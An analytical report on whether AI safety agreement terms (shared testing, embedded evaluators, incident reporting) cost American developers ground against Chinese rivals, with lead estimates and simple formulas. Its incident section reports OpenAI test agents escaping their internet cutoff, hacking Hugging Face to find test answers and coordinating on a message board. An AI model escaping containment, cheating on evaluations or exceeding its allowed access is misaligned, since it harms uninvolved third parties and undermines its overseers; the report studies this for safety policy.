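# Which terms of an AI safety agreement let foreign competitors gain ground

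## What a foreign free rider gains, and how to count the ground lost

In an AI safety agreement, companies or states that develop artificial intelligence accept common duties. These may include testing models before release, reporting incidents, holding back a model that shows a dangerous ability, or limiting how fast they build the next one. Companies and states that accept the duties are signatories, and other developers and states are outsiders. Most of the debate concerns American companies and their Chinese competitors, because American companies build the frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time) and Chinese companies are the closest behind.

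The usual objection to signing is that Chinese laboratories gain if American ones bind themselves. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". People who want a slowdown feel the same pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, acknowledging that no laboratory could ease off alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says countries face the same problem, because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat.

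Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, argues for slowing down but accepts that foreign competitors could gain ground as a result. In his September 2026 essay, quoted at length in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, and that beyond this amount Chinese projects "will pull ahead". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of global AI governance. Since Amodei pairs slower American development with continued controls on chip exports, a Chinese reader might well not see the plan as a free ride.

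### Two kinds of free-riding

Free-riding means benefiting from something without sharing the burden of providing it. In arguments about AI agreements, people use the term for two different benefits, only one of which harms the signatories.

The harmless kind of free riding uses safety knowledge. Suppose the signatories pay for research into detecting a model that deceives its testers, and publish the method. A laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou can use it free the next day. The signatories lose no ground, and they gain if the foreign model becomes less dangerous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that other companies will adopt safety techniques once someone has published them. At present, free safety research seems to leave the outsider little extra money for capability. Industry observers cited by Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China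 follow suit*, believe that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. If so, a free method would mostly add safety work that nobody there was paying for. But some safety techniques also help the outsider compete, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is a better product.

The kind of free riding that harms the signatories occurs when they slow down and the outsider does not, which narrows their lead. Sacks and Amodei have this kind in mind, and only this kind should count as ground lost.

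It also matters which country the outsider is in. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. If customers move from Anthropic to Google, Anthropic loses ground but the United States does not, because the best American model arrives no later than it would have. By Amodei's account, American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone is likely to fall behind its American rivals well before the United States falls behind other countries. Congress can also pass a law to end free-riding by American companies, but it cannot do the same for a developer in China.

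An agreement among companies therefore carries different risks from an agreement among states. A company agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei concedes some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A state can impose the duty on every developer in its territory. That stops Google or Meta from gaining at Anthropic's expense, but it also slows every American developer relative to foreign ones. If China signs too, its laboratories are no longer outsiders, and the risk is that they don't comply.

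### How a term costs ground

A duty can weaken the signatories' position in four ways: it can divert money and staff, delay the work, disclose information, or lose sales.

Money is the easiest loss to estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of the main American safety bills of 2025, the year it was written. The bills required companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and tell the government what they found. The essay puts the testing at about $25 million for a large company, against a likely $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model of the GPT-6 generation. People at AI laboratories who were consulted for the essay said complexity, staff time and delay would cost far more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs for everything. The essay allows another 1% for the next round of demands.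 A developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large. The essay estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power equals a lead of one to two years, so the loss comes to between three and six days.

That calculation covers reporting and testing but not a duty to slow down, and it counts staff only as an expense. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical people from capability teams to security and safety work and is moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads. These people are harder to replace than money equal to 1% of a training budget.

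Delay is a more direct loss. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which quotes the remark, is sceptical of the later six-week delay to pretraining because nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original date. Amodei also says, in a footnote reported by the Russian magazine Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, that smaller-scale work continues and will recover some of the six weeks, though by no means all. Only the delay that remains after this catching up should count as ground lost.

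An agreement's duties can themselves cause information to leak. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains that trailing laboratories already learn from leading ones through researchers' gossip, staff who change employers, and reverse engineering of whatever is public. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough to start others working on it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. A term that makes signatories describe their models to more people could help trailing laboratories learn more, depending on what the signatories must describe and to whom.

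Lost sales are the least certain item. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. A company with less revenue can buy fewer chips, so a sale lost this year can slow its progress next year. But the lost customer may not switch to a Chinese supplier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that American companies would lose revenue in a slowdown but questions whether all of it would go to Chinese laboratories.

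A simple formula puts these losses together. It is only an illustration, with no standing in the literature:

**new lead = L − D(1 − s) − K**

L is the present lead, in months, of the signatories' best models over the outsiders' best. D is the delay, in months, that the term causes. K is the number of months of progress that disclosure gives outsiders. The dependence share, s, is the fraction of a delay among the leaders that outsiders also suffer because they learn from the leaders or copy them, for instance by training on the answers of American models. Chinese laboratories carry on exactly as before if s is 0, but if s is 1 they slow down by as much as the Americans, so a delay doesn't shorten the lead.

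With a nine-month lead, a 1.5-month delay (roughly Anthropic's six weeks, if every American developer had to match it) and no disclosure, the lead falls to 7.5 months if Chinese laboratories lose no time (s = 0). If they lose half as much time as American developers (s = 0.5), or 0.75 months, the lead falls only to 8.25 months.

Amodei's September warning is the case in which s and K are both zero, so the most time the leaders can lose without falling behind is L. Any dependence raises that limit. At s = 0.5, it would take a delay of eighteen months, not nine, to use up a nine-month lead. The formula leaves out a good deal. It includes money and lost sales only once they cause delay, and a duty that applies to every new model may add D again each time. It also assumes that L is known.

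### How large the lead is

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two meanings of a lead in months. The backward-looking gap is the age of the American model that the best Chinese model now equals. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's best American model. An agreement affects the forward-looking gap, but that gap is a forecast, and nearly all published measurements are of the backward-looking gap.

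Epoch AI has used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to compare Chinese models with American ones and open-weight models with closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* summarises a study by the UK's AI Security Institute of Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks only. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as The Decoder reported. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used data on the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). The most recent figure is an Epoch estimate cited by Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI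 ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

| Comparison | Gap in months | Period or date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 | 2023 to December 2025 |
| Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks (Epoch AI) | 4 on average | January to May 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5, CAISI's tests (The Decoder) | 8 | May 2026 |
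| Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models, cyber tasks (NDTV) | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | July 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, length of task (Tom's Hardware) | 4.4 | September 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 (Chinese) and Claude Opus 5.5 (American), Epoch's estimate (Ahmed) | 6 to 7 | November 2026 |

The lower figures mostly come from comparing open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons can differ, since an American company can publish an open-weight model and a Chinese company can keep its best one closed, but in practice they overlap a good deal. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 151.6 points in Epoch's May table, against 159.35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. That difference is close to the average open-closed gap of 8 points.

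The sources disagree about how the gap is changing. CAISI found it widening, while the British figures show it shrinking. The Decoder remarked that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap and that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own. Mozilla has a stake too, as an advocate of open models. A model can also lag briefly in one kind of cyber test and much longer in another. In July the British institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The official summary, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), includes results from a test in which a model receives a software vulnerability and must build a complete working attack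 from it.

Release dates understate the lead. ChinaTalk notes that Epoch dates a model from the day the public can use it, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months and Chinese laboratories tend to publish quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to correct for this, raising the lead from seven months to nine. The correction is one writer's estimate, but it is in the right direction and is the best reason for using L = 9 in the example above.

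In November, Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, in the wording that both Parekh and Freedom Bunker report. He gives a ceiling, which is compatible with a lead of four months and is not an estimate of nine.

Percentages are much less useful than months for measuring the gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, said the performance gap "has effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* gives the Arena scores behind this figure: 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. Arena users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and the scores work like chess ratings. A 39-point lead means the leader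 should win about 56 votes in 100. The 2.7% comes from dividing 39 by 1,464, which is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. Votes also reward pleasant answers to ordinary questions, which may be why Stanford can write that the two countries "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025" while Epoch finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American.

Other percentages vary just as much. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a shortfall of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro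 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, a shortfall of 28%. Rankings are no steadier. Kimi K3 became no worse, but it fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The largest American advantage is in computing power, though estimates of its size differ because they count different things. ChinaTalk uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours says the United States produces about 50 times as much as China. Astral Codex Ten compared the two countries' totals in 2025 and found that the United States had ten times as much. AI Futures Project, a forecasting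 group, uses a ratio of about five and expects this to give the United States a lead of only three to six months, in part because each country's chips are split among many companies and uses.

The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling. Chinese models are only six or seven months behind, and the institute attributes most of the gap between the two figures to copying from American models. The advantage in models therefore has to be measured separately from the advantage in chips, and L refers to the advantage in models.

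L is only part of a country's position. According to Brookings, Beijing's "AI Plus" programme aims to put AI to work in manufacturing, health care, education and government, and a country can do that well with models several months old. In Astral Codex Ten's view, China means to compete on this kind of adoption, and safety rules for the largest developers barely affect it. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, counts adoption and global distribution as well as model intelligence in the lead it says democracies should hold by 2028.

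How alarming any term looks depends on the choice of L. A six-week delay with no dependence uses up more than a third of a four-month lead but an eighth of a twelve-month one. Better measurement might narrow that range, but Qian doubts that it would settle the political debate. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could safely slow down, none had a clear answer.

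## Shared testing and outside evaluators

Large AI developers already test their own models for dangerous abilities. An agreement on testing requires them to use comparable tests and lets outside evaluators check the work. This costs little compared with training a model. A signatory can still lose ground to foreign developers if they learn something useful from the tests, or if it has to stop work until its model passes.

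### What a shared protocol contains

Companies that want comparable results need to give every model the same tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and agree on how to run the tests. A model's score on a task can vary widely with how the tester words the instructions, which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. Without a common method, a company could report a low score for a dangerous ability because it hadn't tried hard to bring the ability out. A testing protocol also specifies who reports which results to whom and how much outside assessors may see.

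A forum post, *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, describes a form of shared testing that companies could start quickly. They would agree on one way of running public benchmarks, apply it to their current and retired models, and publish the results in a report that they all sign. Companies could also hand their private tests to a third party, which would release the results and keep the questions secret. The post cites Euro NCAP as a precedent. It has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, and carmakers take part voluntarily.

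Foreign developers would gain very little from shared testing. They can already download public benchmarks, and they wouldn't see the questions in private tests. A score shows what a model can do without showing how its developer built it.

### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed much deeper access as part of a wider plan to slow AI development. Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, whatever its competitors did, and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

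Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal a "great idea" on social media and said his company would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety.

Anthropic said on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand redactions, only in narrow categories fixed in advance.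 METR may say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

METR alone has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, an organisation investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redaction. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists what Anthropic looks for in an evaluator of frontier models: sufficient access, freedom to publish, financial and operational independence from the company, and expertise, including the ability to notice when a test has gone wrong because the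 model is only pretending to be well behaved.

Less is documented about OpenAI. According to CNA, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Reuters also reported that Anthropic had since become more open in its negotiations. In November, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators and proposed that legislation on frontier AI should include them.

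Some critics doubt that the arrangement provides much oversight. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. Krell says big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, while METR's six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that independent auditing would remain "company-controlled" until companies make firm, public commitments. An evaluation with enough people and authority to satisfy Krell would take up more of the company's time than this one.

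### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits".

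Each company promises internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

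The companies also promise to meet to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce a shared testing protocol, which the companies don't have yet. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Two signatories could comply and still produce results that nobody can compare.

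This lets China gain almost no ground. The four layers do not require any company to describe its methods to a foreign developer. When a control fails, the company must fix it but does not have to stop training for a set period. Most of the remaining burden is staff time.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, expects foreign companies like his to lose out. In response to Amodei's essay, he said that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would be agreeing on the standards for everyone. His objection also applies to the accord. A testing agreement could widen the signatories' commercial advantage if customers or governments come to expect a certificate that only large American companies can easily obtain.

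### How much the testing costs

Astral Codex Ten estimates that American safety bills would shorten the country's lead by three to six days. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, began with the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar tests, guessing that METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo Research about $15 million. Companies pay better than nonprofits, so he assumed that a laboratory would spend $25 million to repeat this work itself. On that assumption, the tests alone would add at most 0.1% to the cost of a training run. He settled on a total of 1% to include complexity, staff and delay.

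He meant the second 1%, for later demands, to cover outside auditing and checks on where chips are. Embedded evaluators therefore fall under this allowance, though he admits he didn't know the exact details of the rules it would cover. With both allowances, the same budget buys 1/1.02 as much training, so the tenfold advantage shrinks to 9.8.

These inputs are rough. Alexander compares a nonprofit's spending over a year with the cost of a single training run, although a company may train several models in a year. The two nonprofits were testing models already open to the public, which is easier than examining an unfinished model inside a company. Their budgets also leave out the host's effort, and Anthropic has said that an earlier collaboration with METR needed significant science and engineering support from its own staff. Altman, who favours these measures, wrote that "interventions like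 safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.)

Alexander considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such rules might accumulate. His own exchange rate, by which a tenfold advantage in computing power equals one to two years, shows how much that would matter:

| Rise in training cost | Tenfold advantage becomes | Lead lost |
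|---|---|---|
| 2% (his estimate) | 9.8 | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 | 15 to 30 days |
| 100% (ten rules at 10% each) | 5 | 3.6 to 7.2 months |

Only the cost in the last row would threaten a nine-month lead, and no testing rule now under discussion would cost nearly that much. Sixty outside evaluators, ten times METR's present team, would cost $60 million a year at a generous $1 million each, or 0.24% of the cost of a $25 billion training run.

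Alexander isn't sure that safety rules reduce the American lead. California's SB 53, one of the laws whose costs he estimated, makes large developers report how they protect the weights of unreleased models, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Better protection against theft would help preserve the lead. He also compares the effect of testing with that of selling advanced chips to China, which in the scenario he cites would cut the American advantage in computing power from 10–30x to about 2x.

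All of this supports the view that testing and disclosure cost little. But the calculation expresses every burden as a percentage increase in cost, and a company can't always use money to avoid a delay or take back leaked information.

### What tests can teach a rival

Joint testing with China would expose more than a protocol among American companies, because the rival would help to design and run the tests. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks in such cooperation:

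- Safety research may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It may help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It may expose secrets about something other than AI. A team that studies how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, may need to know in detail how that infrastructure works.
- A hostile participant may use the access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor, a secret way in, in software that both sides use.

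Of these risks, only the danger that the rival benefits more would directly shorten the lead. It belongs under K in the formula, the months of progress that disclosure gives to others. A discovery that speeds up both countries equally does not change the lead, though it may make the world more dangerous. The remaining two risks concern national security more broadly and could matter a great deal even if the lead in AI never changed.

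Bucknall and colleagues then apply the four risks to four kinds of joint work.

| Joint work | What could go wrong | A safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: confirming claims, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance | Confirm only agreed facts, and develop the tools in public |
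| Protocols: written standards and best practices | A state steers the standard to suit its own companies | Write down what everyone already knows |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | A participant uses the computers for its own models, or tampers with the software | Share general testing software, such as the British institute's *Inspect* |
| Evaluations: measuring what models can do | A participant learns how to get more out of its own models, or gains privileged access to someone else's | Test for false or biased answers, and keep the test data private |

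They judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mostly confirms claims already made. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a company used doesn't improve anyone's model. They compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols are low-risk because they set down existing knowledge, so nobody has to reveal anything new.

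Evaluations are harder to share because of elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. To find out whether a model could help build a weapon, a tester has to try hard to make it succeed, and the techniques that work often improve performance on other tasks too. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, significantly improved performance on many tasks, and the instruction is now built into some reasoning models. A precise test for a dangerous skill also gives a target to anyone who wants a model with that skill.

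Bucknall and colleagues still don't reject joint evaluations. Their ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement, and it covers only risks, leaving the benefits to later work. It's a useful guide to what to share first, but it gives no figure for K.

Embedded evaluators pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from them because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The six evaluators from METR are bound by contract, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of people since its founding, so six more add little to the number who could leak something or be targeted by spies. Published reports would reach a Chinese laboratory more easily, and their redactions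 are meant to keep out information that could help competitors or attackers.

But secrecy also hinders evaluation. A person familiar with the laboratories' earlier dealings with evaluators told Reuters that assessors may need information a company regards as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risks. Each redaction protects some of the lead but makes the result harder for the public to check.

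### When work has to wait for a test

Evaluators don't slow a company down much if they only watch, comment and publish, but they can if the company must satisfy them before it continues. Amodei's essay points toward such a requirement, since he describes pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe "and for third party evaluators to confirm this".

The length of such a delay is hard to know in advance. Suppose that a round of testing takes half a month, that repairing a model after a failure takes one month, and that all other development waits. If the chance of passing is the same in every round, call it p, the company needs 1/p rounds on average, and one fewer repair than rounds. The average delay in months is then:

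**D = 0.5/p + (1/p − 1)**

The average delay is a little under one month with an 80% chance of passing, two months with a 50% chance, and six and a half months with a 20% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why limiting the length of each test doesn't limit the total delay. If a company had a nine-month lead and Chinese laboratories carried on as before, a 20% chance of passing would leave it with an average lead of two and a half months. In the worst case, nobody knows how to repair a fault, and the formula gives no finite answer.

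A company would lose less time to testing if it kept working on other models during the test, and if evaluators followed the training from the start instead of beginning their work when it ends. If Krell is right that six people can barely keep up with one company's documents, requiring their approval would create a queue and delay even a perfectly safe model. In that case, hiring fifty more evaluators would be worthwhile, because their salaries would cost far less than another month of delay.

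### Testing in parallel

Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country tests its own developers' models under its own rules, with no common test, because it considers testing necessary for its own security whatever the other does. The two governments then exchange selected information about new threats and about ways to detect and contain dangerous abilities. Experts can discuss less sensitive subjects in unofficial meetings.

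Neither country accepts a duty to the other, so neither can lose time waiting for the other's approval. The main risk comes from the information they share. Sheehan acknowledges that learning how to test for an ability can come close to learning how to build it, and he would share a technique only if it helped safety far more than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If American developers already used that technique, a Chinese laboratory that adopted it would gain a little ground, which Sheehan evidently considers acceptable. Where sharing technical detail seems too risky, he suggests that officials discuss their general approach to testing instead.

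The exchange would go both ways. China has had mandatory registration and testing of models for some time, and Sheehan thinks its regulations have not dramatically slowed innovation. Bucknall and colleagues also mention voluntary safety commitments drafted by a Chinese government think tank and signed by several leading developers. Chinese laboratories are outside the White House Accord, but they still have testing duties. The early Chinese rules dealt mainly with what AI systems put online, so they are weak evidence of how much testing for cyberattacks or biological weapons would slow innovation.

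Sheehan doesn't want Beijing to offer safety work in return for looser American controls on chip exports, because he thinks a government that tests its models only as a concession will do it badly. He also doesn't expect either side to take the other at its word, but each can often tell from a long technical conversation whether the other has really worked on a risk it claims to take seriously. An inspector could establish far more, and Sheehan accepts that such conversations may not be enough if the technology becomes much more dangerous.

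## Sharing information about incidents

An incident report describes something that went wrong with an AI system so that others can avoid the same failure. A duty to share such reports need not delay anyone's training. It could shrink the signatories' lead almost entirely through K, the months of progress that disclosure gives to outsiders, and K is close to zero for most reports.

### The attack on Hugging Face

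In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, meaning they could use tools to work through long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet, but they reached it anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, puts the number of agents at nearly 700.

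Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the connection came about after OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies needed very little information to identify the attacker, and none of it concerned how to build a model.

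OpenAI released what it knew in stages, beginning with a software flaw that its agents had exploited before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | Recipient | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | JFrog, the maker of the software | The flaw |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably involved in the break-in |
| 21 July | The public | A first notice of the incident |
| 5 August | A security conference, Black Hat | A timeline of events |
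| 26 August | The public | OpenAI's technical report and an outside report |

OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wrote the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They studied how the agents reasoned and worked together, and spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

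OpenAI gives more detail about the causes in its own report. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and the agents turned to other methods when they got stuck. They left messages for one another on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round the limits of a task, which made them more likely to do it again. OpenAI also admits that it missed warnings. An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they decided to let the test continue. Axios made this failure the headline of *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

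Any laboratory that runs similar tests can use these findings to remove impossible tasks, watch for messages between agents, stop a test at the first alert, and keep more safeguards on. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT. Companies that use JFrog's software learned that they needed to install fixes, and security teams elsewhere learned what a large group of agents can do.

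A competitor that wants a stronger model would find much less. The report shows what kind of behaviour training produced, with a few examples and some graphs, but it doesn't explain how to train a stronger model. The most useful part for a rival is probably the account of cheating. A model that gets its reward by copying an answer hasn't learned the skill the task was meant to teach, so a laboratory that prevents cheating may get a more capable model as well as a safer one. But developers have known about this problem for at least ten years, so one more description of it is likely to help a rival only slightly.

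### Why a warning costs the sender so little

A laboratory in Hangzhou that reads the two reports and fixes its own test environment is free-riding, just as it would be if it used published safety research. This is harmless because the laboratory avoids an accident without getting any closer to the frontier.

OpenAI also gains from the repair. Agents that escape in Hangzhou can attack a server in Virginia as easily as one in China, and the July agents used the accounts and systems of companies uninvolved in the test. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If a warning reduces the chance of a billion-dollar accident by one percentage point, it is worth $10 million to whoever would bear the loss, even if the laboratory that heeds it gives nothing in return.

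An incident can delay a company's work even if the company doesn't report it. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack, along with the models derived from it. The accident caused this delay, and OpenAI would have needed to investigate even if it had published nothing. But publicity can add to the delay if customers or politicians demand a longer stop than the company would have chosen. A duty to report therefore carries some risk of lost time, and the amount depends on how people react to the news.

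### What a report can give away

A report can do damage if it describes a software flaw before anyone has repaired it. The agents found several unknown flaws in JFrog's software, and any criminal or foreign intelligence service could have tried them on other companies that use it. Most such attacks would do harm without changing the lead in AI, except for theft from an AI company. OpenAI's agents took control of parts of its research systems, and an intruder who got as far might look for the weights of an unreleased model. A stolen copy would give a competitor months of progress at once.

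Training methods are harder to protect, because people who want to prevent the next accident need to know about them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should ask whether the misbehaviour came from particular runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, and whether the developer's planned remedy deals with the cause. Investigators would have to look at the tasks and the rewards, the details a competitor would most like to see. Investigators who explain an accident more fully may therefore have to keep more of their findings private.

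Reports can also reveal how capable an unreleased model is. OpenAI disclosed that an internal research model did most of the hacking. It said the model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and that its training was meant to improve persistence and cooperation between agents. This could encourage a laboratory short of chips, since it suggests that much of the model's ability came from its training rather than greater size. But the hint is general, and many developers were already trying to build agents that work longer and cooperate better.

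### Filters on what signatories share

Delay is the simplest protection against the first of these dangers. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog privately and helped it check the repairs. The detailed public report came 51 days after the first private one. This delay protects users who install the repair, but it leaves other laboratories unaware of a danger they may share. OpenAI reported the first flaw, tightened its controls and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. Other laboratories might have wanted to know by then that agents were looking for ways out, and OpenAI could have told them without naming the software.

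Companies can also redact incident reports. OpenAI's report calls one affected business "Organization 1", and readers lose little by not knowing its name. The outside investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This helps readers, who can't judge for themselves what is missing.

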